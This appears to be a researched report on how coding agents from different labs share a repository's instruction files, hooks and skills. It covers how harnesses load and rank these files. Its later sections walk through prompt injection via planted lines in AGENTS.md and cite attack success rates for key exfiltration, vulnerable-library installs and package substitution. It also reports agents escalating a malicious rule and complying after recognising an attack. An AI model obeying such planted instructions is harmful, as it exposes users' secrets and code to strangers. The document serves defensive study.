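# Safety when coding agents from different labs take turns in one shared project

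## How agents from different labs come to share one project

A coding agent is an AI program that takes a request in plain English, reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and reports back. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub each offer one. A project's files are normally kept in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change, and a repository isn't tied to one company's agent. A developer may use Anthropic's Claude Code in the morning and OpenAI's Codex CLI after lunch, while a colleague assigns a bug to GitHub Copilot. All three agents work with the same files, including some that the team wrote to limit what agents do. Which of those limits apply to a given agent depends first on what the agent consists of.

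### Model and harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run tests. Developers now call this software the harness. Kasper (2026) explains in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* that the harness in Microsoft's code editor assembles the text the model sees, declares which tools the model may call, and runs the calls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and examines the source code of eleven harnesses to see what they contain.

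Safety controls vary greatly between harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness studied, is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex has written policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and networks a command can reach. The same model would therefore face very different safeguards against carrying out a bad idea in each harness.

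People often confuse the model with the harness, partly because the product names overlap. A developer using Copilot in VS Code can pick a Claude model from a menu. According to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, this does not switch to the Claude harness, because Copilot's software still prepares the prompt and applies the permissions. Changing only the model does, however, change some of the tools and instructions the harness supplies. Kasper reports that, as of May 2026, the Copilot harness gave Claude models one tool for editing files and GPT models another, and sent different standing instructions even to successive versions of Claude.

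### One session, step by step

Larkspur is an invented project, a small web shop, and it serves as the running example. Its repository has a folder named "secrets" that holds the shop's payment keys. The team has added three safeguards for any agent that works there:

- AGENTS.md, an instruction file. This is a plain text file that a harness loads so that the agent knows how to work in the project. Larkspur's has two rules that matter here: stay out of the secrets folder, and ask before adding a dependency (an outside library that the shop's code would rely on).
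- A skill for security checks. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which explains how to do one kind of task, and often some scripts. Larkspur's skill has a script that scans changed code for common security holes.
- A hook. This is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment. Anthropic's guide to hooks lists such uses as tidying a file after each edit or blocking a command before it runs. Larkspur's hook blocks commands that touch the secrets folder.

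A developer opens Larkspur and asks for invoices that customers can download as PDFs. Before the model sees this request, the harness builds a prompt around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this. The prompt is a list of items, each with a message role that indicates how much weight the model should give the text. The roles, from highest priority to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. Here "developer" means roughly whoever configures the software around the model, and "user" means the person typing. Codex first inserts a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, then any standing instructions from configuration and instruction files, then a note on the current folder, and finally the request. According to the Agent Skills site, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill at the start.

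The model responds to this prompt with either a final message or a tool call, which is a short, structured text request that names a tool and its arguments. For example, the model might call for a search of the whole repository for the word "invoice". Larkspur's hook blocks that search because it would include the secrets folder, and the harness returns the block to the model as the result of the call. The model then sends a call for a narrower search, which the hook allows. The harness next checks its permissions, the settings that determine which actions run at once, which need a person's approval and which never run. It then runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of such calls. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no call.

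Some rounds later, the model needs a library for making PDFs. The hook doesn't apply, because the library has nothing to do with the secrets folder. The sentence in AGENTS.md is the only thing in the repository that covers this case. If the model follows it, the model stops and asks the developer. Otherwise it installs the library, unless the harness requires approval for installation commands, a setting Larkspur's team may never have looked at.

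The security check comes last. When the model judges that a task matches a skill's description, it reads the full SKILL.md and may then run the script. Larkspur's scan is ordinary, dependable software once it starts, but nothing forces the model to start it.

### Rules that a model reads and rules that software enforces

The secrets folder and the PDF library show two kinds of rule: text rules, which work only if the model follows them, and enforced rules, where a program blocks the action whatever the model has written. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the contents of its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells developers to use a hook for anything that must not happen. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

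Text rules affect what agents do. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small tasks from ten repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, and the median output was about 17% shorter with the file. But they measured speed and cost, not whether Codex obeyed any particular line, and a file that saves an agent some searching could produce these numbers even if the agent ignored every prohibition in it. They also cite earlier research which found that security instructions were comparatively rare in such files, so Larkspur's team is more careful than most.

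Enforced rules have gaps too, because each is enforced by a particular piece of software over particular actions. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from elsewhere, such as those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services), are outside the sandbox and have to supply their own protection. VS Code can give an agent a separate working copy of the files, called a worktree. According to VS Code's documentation, a worktree is not a security boundary, because commands can still reach the network and files outside the copy.

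Four parties set these rules, and their rules can all apply in the same session.

The lab that trained the model shaped its refusal boundary, the line between requests that the agent carries out and requests that it declines. This boundary doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because nobody has to write it into the prompt and no separate program checks it. It stays with the model, so a Claude model running inside Copilot's harness still has Anthropic's training.

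The harness maker writes the standing instructions, chooses the tools and decides which approval modes exist. It is often also the lab, as with Anthropic and Claude Code, which is one reason people confuse the two. When someone uses a Claude model in Copilot, the harness maker and the lab are different companies.

The developer's employer can impose managed settings, which neither the developer nor the repository can override. It can also give agents written instructions, but these don't have the same force. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators place a CLAUDE.md file on every machine, but its documentation recommends that file for guidance and managed settings for anything that needs enforcing.

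The last set of rules comes from the repository, meaning from whoever can change its files. At Larkspur, that is the team, which protects the secrets folder with a written instruction and a hook but covers dependencies with a written instruction alone. In an open-source project, it may be many people who have never met.

### Where the shared files came from

Two of Larkspur's three safeguards use formats that began inside one company and now belong to no single one.

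AGENTS.md was the first shared format. According to OpenAI (2025), it arose because Codex needed a predictable place to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and tests. OpenAI dates the release to August 2025, and the first recorded change on the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* project page is from 19 August. The format's own site, AGENTS.md, credits Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory as well as Codex. The two accounts are compatible if the file started at OpenAI and the others helped to make it general. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI contributed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that OpenAI had founded with Anthropic and the payments company Block. By then, more than 60,000 open-source projects used it. The format has no required fields, and projects can use any headings.

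Skills spread the other way, from Anthropic outwards. Anthropic launched them for Claude in October 2025, and according to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), outside developers had written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode within weeks. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025 and gave it to the same foundation on 22 October 2026. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. More than 70 agent products support it, and people have published about a million skills.

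Shared skills bring in a lot of code written by strangers. Anthropic first described skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), where it warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to leak data. It advised people to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the bundled files of any others. A year later, security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on the standard's proposed roadmap.

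The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists ten projects, including AGENTS.md, Agent Skills, MCP and a sandbox platform, but none is a format for hooks. What agreement exists on hooks has come from copying. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word between April and July 2026. This is awkward for a shared project, because the industry has standardised the files that a model reads but left the checks that software enforces mostly to each harness maker.

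### Switching agents is ordinary

This matters because many teams use more than one agent. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* lists Copilot, Claude and Codex as options for new sessions, although Codex needs extra setup and an administrator can turn off Claude and Codex. On GitHub's website, a team can assign one issue to Copilot and the next to Claude or Codex, though this feature is still in public preview. According to GitHub's documentation, each agent responds with a pull request, a proposed change for a person to review. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, describes engineers at Block who use one internal library of several hundred skills with whichever agent they prefer, whether Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp.

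Software now also does some of the switching. Docker's agent can delegate coding tasks to Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses. OpenHands, one of the eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, runs Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines. With these tools, the person who made the request may not have chosen the harness.

The second agent usually gets less information about the first one's work than one might expect. VS Code has a handoff that carries over the conversation, but only its older built-in harness can start one, and Microsoft will remove that harness in February 2027. Sessions in the Copilot and Claude harnesses can receive a handoff but can't pass one on. An experimental feature puts chats from different harnesses side by side in one session, but each chat is still a separate conversation. If a developer at Larkspur tells Claude Code in the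 morning never to touch the checkout page, Codex will most likely not have that instruction in the afternoon.

The repository reliably passes from one agent to the next. It carries Larkspur's sentence about the secrets folder, which any agent whose harness loads AGENTS.md will have in its prompt. It also carries the hook's file, but hooks follow the selected harness, according to VS Code's guide. A harness that does not look for the file, or cannot interpret it, will run the command the hook was meant to block, with no sign that anything is missing. The hook, the rule Larkspur's team trusted most, may therefore stop working when the agent changes.

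## Two instruction files in one repository

Dawarich is an open-source web application for recording where you have been. By October 2026, about 10,600 GitHub users had starred it. The top folder of its repository holds an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md with different formatting rules. In AGENTS.md, the maintainers ask agents to check JavaScript with a tool called Prettier. In CLAUDE.md, they require another tool, Biome, for JavaScript and CSS, with an option that makes it rewrite the files instead of only listing problems.

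Inconsistent semicolons do no harm, but the same split could affect Larkspur's rule about the secrets folder, which is a sentence in AGENTS.md. If someone adds a CLAUDE.md with useful notes on testing and nothing about secrets, whether an agent receives the rule depends on which file its harness loads.

### How often the files differ

Shanto, Islam and colleagues open *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) with the example of Dawarich. They started from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to 116,211 open-source repositories. They split the repositories at the median number of stars, drew 500 at random from each half, and searched all 1,000 for instruction files by name. They found 1,677 AGENTS.md files, 1,107 CLAUDE.md files, 538 Copilot instruction files and 65 Cursor rule files in an older format, for a total of 3,387.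 Every repository in the sample had already received a pull request from an agent, so the figures don't describe GitHub as a whole.

According to the paper, 42.2% of the popular repositories with instruction files keep two or more formats, against 21.6% in the less popular half. Both percentages look too low, because they would come to about 194 repositories in all, and the paper counts 231 that have both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The numbers fit if 42.2% is a share of all 500 popular repositories, in which case nearly two thirds of those with any instruction file keep two or more formats. The paper also counts a CLAUDE.md that only imports AGENTS.md as a second format, although its instructions can't diverge from those in AGENTS.md. Even so, Dawarich is not unusual in keeping more than one format.

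To see whether the files agree, the researchers matched sections on the same topic from files of different formats in the same repository, and two people judged a random sample of 386 pairs. In 126 pairs the guidance was the same in different words, and in 198 it was different but compatible. The remaining 62 (16.1%) were divergent, meaning that an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, an agent might install libraries with npm under one section and with pnpm under the other. The annotators found no outright contradictions, where an agent could not follow both sections.

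Only 186 of the pairs (48.2%) covered the same part of a project. In another 193, the sections belonged to different folders or components, where maintainers may want different instructions. So the 16.1% figure may overstate accidental disagreement.

However, the comparison could easily miss the worst cases for safety. The pairs come only from topics that both files cover, so the sample excludes any security section in AGENTS.md that has no counterpart in CLAUDE.md. A prohibition that appears in only one of two security sections could also count as compatible, because an agent with both files could obey it without conflict, but an agent that gets only the other file never sees the prohibition.

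Many files have no security section. Shanto and colleagues found a section on security or secrets in 29.9% of files, averaged over the four formats, while *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports security instructions in only 14.8%. Such sections probably became more common over the year, since Shanto and colleagues recorded 116 additions of security headings and 18 removals, but the two studies also sampled different files. The earlier one took 2,303 files from the top folders of repositories with at least five stars, and left out Cursor. The later one also took files from subfolders, nearly six per repository that had any, and its average gives the 65 Cursor files the same weight as the 1,677 AGENTS.md files. Pooling all the files gives about 33%. Neither study's figure captures every safety rule. For example, Larkspur's sentence about the secrets folder could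 equally be classified under "do and don't rules", a heading that the later study applies to 81.2% of files on average.

The editing history suggests how files drift apart. Of the 448 files whose edits the researchers could trace, 40.4% had a single recorded edit, the median was two, and one contributor typically made all of a file's edits. These counts probably understate how often the files were edited, because AIDev holds only pull requests that agents submitted and omits changes that people committed by hand.

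When developers edit these files also varies by format. About two thirds of CLAUDE.md edits came in the same pull request as a code change, while just over half of AGENTS.md edits were made separately. Nearly half of the edits to Copilot's file followed an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. A pull request that updates CLAUDE.md may therefore leave AGENTS.md out of date. The maintainer can't easily search for the matching section either, because the two files usually cover almost the same topics but fewer than a third of their headings use the same wording.

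### Which files each harness loads

The harness determines which instruction files an agent gets, as Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code* explains. The table combines current documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor with OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* and *Advanced Configuration* and Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*.

| Harness | Project files it loads by default | Order and size limits | When files conflict |
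|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md; AGENTS.md only where neither exists | Outermost folder down to the working folder; skips files over 4 MiB | No file overrides another, and Claude may follow either |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | Repository's top folder down to the working folder; 32,768 bytes | AGENTS.md displaces any fallback file that the configuration names for the same folder |
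| Copilot CLI | .github/copilot-instructions.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md | Combines them and removes identical copies | No general order |
| Cursor | .cursor/rules, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Places rules at the start of the model's context | Team rules beat project rules, which beat user rules |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Global file first; joins all files and sends them with every prompt | No file replaces another |

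In Dawarich's top folder, Codex would get the Prettier rule and Claude Code would get the Biome rule. Copilot CLI and Cursor would get both, and Gemini CLI would get neither unless the developer had added AGENTS.md to its list of file names. Gemini CLI wouldn't get Larkspur's rule about the secrets folder either. Google's newer Antigravity CLI does load AGENTS.md from the project folder, according to Flutter's *Antigravity CLI*.

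The instruction files Copilot reads vary from product to product, even within one company. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (August 2025) announced support for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md in the agent that works in GitHub's cloud. For Copilot Chat on its website, GitHub lists .github/copilot-instructions.md as the only repository instruction file used. In VS Code, the Copilot harness accepts that file or AGENTS.md.

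Official pages also differ on which Copilot instructions take priority. GitHub defines no general order for Copilot CLI, and Microsoft warns VS Code users not to rely on a universal one. Yet Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* lists five levels of priority. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md share the fourth, so even this list wouldn't determine which of the two takes priority at Dawarich. Organisation-wide instructions come last, whereas Cursor puts team rules first. An employer's written ban on new dependencies would therefore override a contrary line in the repository under Cursor's order, but be overridden by it under Microsoft's.

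Size limits matter less often. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that in 2025 the median AGENTS.md had about 336 words and the median CLAUDE.md 485, while Codex's default limit leaves room for several thousand. In a very long file, though, a rule's position can determine whether the model receives it. Claude Code loads instruction files from subfolders only when Claude works there, and it cuts them off at 40,000 characters for models with a 200,000-token context window (a token is a short piece of text). It adds a note telling Claude to read the rest, but Claude may not do so, so a prohibition is safer near the top.

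### Whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

Published advice conflicts on whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md because its behaviour has changed. An older version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* states that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code began loading AGENTS.md in projects with no CLAUDE.md on 18 September 2026. Five days later, Anthropic extended this to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and to sessions with telemetry turned off. The change applies from version 2.1.277 onwards.

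A CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it stops Claude Code from loading AGENTS.md. So does a CLAUDE.local.md, the file in which a developer keeps private notes for one project. (A developer's general CLAUDE.md, in the .claude folder of their home directory, doesn't have this effect.) Suppose a Larkspur developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md to record the address of a test database. Claude Code then stops loading AGENTS.md for that developer, and the rules on secrets and dependencies disappear from the prompt. Colleagues' sessions are unaffected. In an interactive session, Claude Code prints a line when it loads AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md, so the developer would have to notice that the line was missing.

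A setting can make Claude Code load both files, but it works only from the developer's own settings, a settings file named at launch, or an administrator's managed settings, so Larkspur's team can't turn it on by committing it to the repository. The team can instead commit a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md, and Claude Code will load it alongside any private notes.

### Whether the model follows what it gets

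A model may not follow an instruction file even when the file is in its prompt. Microsoft advises developers to check whether the harness found the file, whether it included the file in the request, and whether the model followed it. The references Copilot lists under some answers can confirm that the file was included, but only the agent's changes and commands can show whether it followed the instructions.

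In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen and colleagues ran several coding agents with and without these files. With the files, the agents tended to follow the instructions, explore more of the project and test more thoroughly, but they also tended to complete fewer tasks and cost over 20% more to run. The researchers concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder, and recommended including only minimal ones. Lulla and colleagues found that Codex runs were shorter with the files than without, which suggests lower costs, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and on what the files contain.

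These results are encouraging for Dawarich's formatting rule, but less so for Larkspur's secrets rule. An instruction to run the tests applies to nearly every task, so researchers have many chances to see whether an agent follows it. A ban on opening a folder matters only on the rare task where opening the folder would help. An agent's general obedience to the file doesn't tell us how often it would break the ban on such a task.

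Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. It also recommends instructions concrete enough to verify. "Ask before adding a dependency" is concrete enough, while "Be careful with new libraries" is too vague to check. Anthropic's advice comes without published measurements, but it is consistent with the finding that extra requirements have downsides.

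### What survives a long session

An agent can also lose a rule partway through a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's input unless the harness adds it back.

After Claude Code compacts a session into a summary, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and adds it to the session in full, according to Anthropic. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder returns only when Claude next works on a file there, and a rule for certain file types returns only when Claude next works on a file of that type. Instructions that the developer typed into the chat are not reloaded. If someone at Larkspur tells Claude in the morning to leave the checkout page alone, that request may not outlast the first summary,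 while a line in the main CLAUDE.md would.

Developers don't always choose when a conversation is summarised. According to Anthropic's release notes, since 30 October 2026 Claude Code in VS Code and in Anthropic's desktop app has summarised conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the developer leaves them idle, and it may continue from the summary at the next message. A developer could come back from lunch to find that the agent has lost agreements they made in the conversation that morning.

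Gemini CLI sends its instruction files with every prompt, according to Google, so those files shouldn't depend on what a summary of the conversation keeps. OpenAI's Codex lets users replace the prompt that produces the summary. A team could write a prompt that asks the model to keep every prohibition, although this would be one more text rule for a model to follow. A rule that must last all day is better kept in a file that the harness reloads than in the conversation.

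### Keeping the files consistent

The simplest way to prevent drift is to keep the rules in one file and have the others import it. Dawarich's maintainers would choose a formatter, record the choice in AGENTS.md and reduce CLAUDE.md to one line, "@AGENTS.md". When Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, it inserts the full text of AGENTS.md at that line. A sentence asking Claude to read AGENTS.md is less reliable, because Claude then gets the rules only if it opens the file.

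Harnesses handle imports differently. According to GitHub, Copilot CLI follows them in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and its own main file but not in GEMINI.md, and it won't load a file from outside the repository into the repository's instructions. Claude Code loads outside files if the developer approves. If the developer declines, it leaves them out and doesn't prompt again. If a company keeps its security rules in one shared folder and imports them into every project, only some of its agents would therefore load them.

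A symbolic link, which makes one file name point to another file, can replace the import. It is riskier on Windows, where Git by default turns a committed link into a plain text file. Anthropic warns that this leaves a one-line CLAUDE.md in place of the instructions. Since that file still counts as a CLAUDE.md, Claude Code wouldn't fall back on AGENTS.md.

Copying the full text into each agent's file avoids relying on links or imports, but the copies become outdated when the original changes. For instance, Claude Code's import command appends AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md once and doesn't carry over later edits. A script could keep the copies current by regenerating them after each change, if somebody checks that it ran and nobody edits a copy by hand.

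Asking a model to write the copies is less dependable. Claude Code can generate a CLAUDE.md from the parts of other agents' files that Claude finds relevant, but a model may misjudge what is relevant. Shanto and colleagues tested a harder version of this task, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote instruction files using retrieved text. Of 278 sections they checked against what developers had written, 19.4% preserved the developers' intent in full, 61.2% preserved part of it and the rest were missing. The partial ones often lacked individual requirements or conditions. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and today's models would probably do much better, but such a rewrite could still lose a condition like "ask before" in Larkspur's dependency rule.

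Some rules apply to only one agent. A team can put Claude's in a short CLAUDE.md that also imports the shared rules. Anthropic gives the example of requiring Claude Code's plan mode for changes to billing code. But Copilot CLI and Cursor also load CLAUDE.md, so a line meant for Claude can end up in another agent's prompt. That is harmless if the line adds a precaution. But if Larkspur's team writes in CLAUDE.md that Claude may install libraries without asking, because a hook in Claude Code checks each one, Copilot may receive the same permission without having its installs checked.

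Teams can at least look for conflicts. Claude Code has an audit command that searches CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and related files for contradictions and outdated instructions, and proposes edits. By default, the command doesn't check Copilot's own file or GEMINI.md. Copilot CLI can list the instruction files it has found for a session and lets the developer switch any of them off.

When the other instruction files import or copy AGENTS.md, a single edit to it changes the instructions for every agent on the project, including an edit that a stranger has slipped into a pull request.

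## One planted instruction read by different agents

Suppose a stranger sends Larkspur a pull request that corrects some spelling mistakes in AGENTS.md and adds an instruction for agents to make PDFs with a library the stranger wrote. The library does make PDFs, but it also sends the shop's payment keys to the stranger. A busy maintainer glances at the spelling corrections and merges everything. When a developer next asks an agent for downloadable invoices, the agent also has the stranger's instruction to use that library.

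Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows a stranger's instructions. Larkspur's hook doesn't help, because the library doesn't open the secrets folder during installation, but later, when the shop's code runs. So a lot depends on how the agent treats the planted line.

### The line's rank

Labs train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI sets out its order in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Neither developers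 nor users can override the hard rules (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with an earlier one and found the order fundamentally unchanged.

A stranger who contributes to a repository is none of these parties, so they have no authority of their own. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, according to Mowshowitz. But the model can't check who wrote which line of AGENTS.md. It gets the team's rules and the stranger's line together, under one message role chosen by the harness. The Spec is also a statement of aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

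OpenAI's models have five message roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The tool role covers the results of commands and searches. Anthropic's and Google's models have four roles in a similar order, according to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined twelve harnesses to see what text each one loads and in which role. To confirm a source, they put a random string in it and looked for the string in the request that the harness sent to the model.

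They confirmed 282 sources, an average of 23.5 per harness. About a quarter were instruction and memory files, and the rest were configuration files, add-on components such as skills, and information about the computer and the project. Nearly two thirds of all sources (183) entered in the system role, which is the highest.

Harnesses differ in the role they give project instruction files. Codex and Claude Code load them as user text. Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code load them as system text, although another passage in the paper lists Kimi CLI's files as user text. Gemini CLI normally loads a project's GEMINI.md as system text too. The tested versions date from around April 2026, and a harness maker can change a role in any release.

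At Larkspur, the planted line has the same rank in Codex as the developer's own messages. If the developer types "don't add any libraries", Codex's model has two contradictory instructions of equal rank. In Qwen Code, the planted line ranks higher, so the stranger's instruction officially takes precedence over the developer's.

Most developers would never type that, though. Models apply their lab's order of authority when instructions conflict, or when low-ranking text asks for something risky. The planted line doesn't conflict with a request for PDF invoices, and choosing a library is routine. The line is in tension with the team's rule to ask before adding a dependency, but both are in AGENTS.md and have the same rank. A model could therefore apply its lab's order correctly and still install the library.

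### How a stranger's text moves up

Li and colleagues describe each source of text by its content, role and scope. Scope is whether the text applies to one session, every session in a project, or everything a user does with the agent on that computer. They define two kinds of escalation, and one move can be both. In a message-role escalation, text gets into a source with a higher role than the one it came from. In a cross-scope escalation, text gets into a source that lasts longer or covers more projects.

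By merging the pull request, the maintainer put the stranger's sentence in AGENTS.md, where it enters every session as user or system text. If an agent had found the sentence on a web page, it would have entered as tool output, which has less authority, and disappeared at the end of the session.

Agents can also do this without a maintainer, because some write to their own instruction or memory files. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Cline can create rule files, Gemini CLI can add to GEMINI.md, and Codex extracts memories from past sessions in the background.

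Li and colleagues tested 1,761 possible moves from a lower source to a higher one, using harmless instructions such as including a greeting in the reply. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the higher source in 74% of cases, and in 58% the agent later acted on it. Within a single harness, Claude Code, the agent acted on the instruction in 61% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96% with GPT-5.4 mini. A model would have more reason to refuse a harmful instruction, but a determined attacker would also word it more carefully than the researchers did with their automatic template.

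Other studies disagree on how easily outside text gets into an agent's own files. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues report that some early attempts with Claude Code and Codex didn't easily succeed. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), published two months later, describes an attack designed to get instructions into memory, which succeeded on average 66.9% of the time on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. The early attempts are probably better evidence that an attack takes effort than that it is impossible. Larkspur's stranger can avoid the difficulty by sending a pull request.

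### Obvious theft and ordinary-looking requests

In early experiments, coding agents often followed planted instructions. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 314 malicious instructions placed in rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generation. The agents ran the harmful commands in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the combination of tool and model. The instructions were worded to hide their purpose, and the agents could run commands without asking for approval.

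Gadgil and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted one harmful rule in its files, and then gave the agent an ordinary task. The three rules tested were to make every new Python file print the engineer's private login key, to use an old version of the PyYAML library with known security holes, and to recommend a particular credit card whenever the engineer asked about money. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, over ten runs each.

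| Agent and model | Code that reveals a login key | Library with known holes | Credit card promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger model from each lab never wrote the code that reveals the key, but nearly always installed the flawed library. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the library because it accepted the instruction but didn't run the installation, so its score isn't a sign of caution. The columns aren't directly comparable because each rule was in a different file, and with ten runs, the rates could vary a lot by chance. In a repeat of the login key test within a longer series, Haiku 4.5's rate was 60% instead of 80%.

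Larkspur's planted line is more like the PyYAML rule than the login key. It names a library for a job that needs one, and you can't tell from the sentence what the library does. The best models in this experiment would probably have followed it.

### What the next agent finds

An agent that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it for the next agent. Gadgil and colleagues also ran series of three sessions in the same workspace, the second of which was an unrelated task. Opus 4.7 refused the login key rule every time, but the rule was still in the file after all ten series. With the credit card rule, Opus typically warned the user, recommended deleting the lines and asked for permission. GPT-5.5 usually replaced the login key rule with a prohibition on exposing secrets, and the original rule survived in only 20% of its series.

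It is not obvious which response is better for a shared project. If Codex deletes the stranger's line at Larkspur, it protects every agent that works there afterwards, but a team may not want an agent to rewrite its safety rules unasked. If Claude Code only warns, the team stays in charge of its file, but later agents are protected only if a developer reads the warning and acts on it before someone else starts a session. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a developer close to a usage limit may switch to a weaker model, and a colleague at Larkspur might prefer a different agent.

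Agents sometimes made things worse for later sessions. In one case, GPT-5.2 didn't recognise the requirement for the flawed PyYAML version as malicious and copied it from a notes file, which an agent reads only if it seems relevant, into AGENTS.md, which Codex always loads. In Li and colleagues' terms, this is a message-role escalation, because the requirement had been tool output when it was in the notes and now enters as user text.

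Haiku 4.5 became less careful after its first mistake, adding the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. The researchers attribute this to Haiku finding the code already in the project and taking it for normal practice. If they are right, a planted line could keep influencing the agent after someone deletes it, because the agent's earlier code would remain as an example. Another lab's agent could learn from the same example, but the experiment doesn't test this because one agent ran every session in a series.

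### A planted line that names a library

The closest experiment to Larkspur's case is from October 2026. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues planted instructions for agents to replace a well-known Python library with a substitute. "Package hallucination" normally means a library name that a model has made up, but here the attacker publishes a real library under the name. The researchers used harmless substitutes on a private server. They tested eight harnesses and 13 models in various combinations, with no human approving individual steps.

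They refined the wording automatically against OpenHands, an open-source harness, running an open model, and then tried it on other agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 used the substitute in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the library, and Cursor used it in 69% to 98%. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands ranged from 39% for NumPy, a very widely used numerical library, to 98% for pandas. Popular libraries were generally harder to replace, perhaps because models have seen so much correct code that uses them.

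The harness also made a large difference. Given the same model (Qwen3-Coder-30B) and the same planted text, OpenCode replaced NumPy in 16% of tasks and Aider in 95%. The researchers attribute such differences to how each harness writes its standing instructions and arranges the prompt. A test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how that model will respond to Larkspur's file in another.

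Wang and colleagues also read the records of all 87 NumPy tasks they gave to Claude Code. In 27 of them, the finished code used the substitute. In three of those, Claude had identified the text as an attack and complied anyway. In another 33 tasks, Claude first wrote code with the substitute, found that it wasn't installed, and, instead of installing it, went back to NumPy. Claude refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and ignored the planted text without comment in 11.

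The 31% success rate for NumPy understates how often Claude followed the planted text. Claude initially did so in 60 of the 87 tasks, but more than half of those attempts failed only because the library was missing from the machine. A slightly more persistent agent would have installed it.

However, most of these tasks asked for a short program written from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, the planted instruction succeeded only 18.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues think the planted text had less influence there because it made up a smaller part of the prompt. Adding invoices to Larkspur is more like the multi-file tasks, so the rates for short programs probably overstate the danger to an established project.

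### What newer models have changed

Newer models appear to be better at recognising blatant theft. In the experiments by Gadgil and colleagues, the older or smaller models sometimes exposed the login key, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. But newer models didn't improve on every kind of planted line. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.2 on both the credit card line and the library line.

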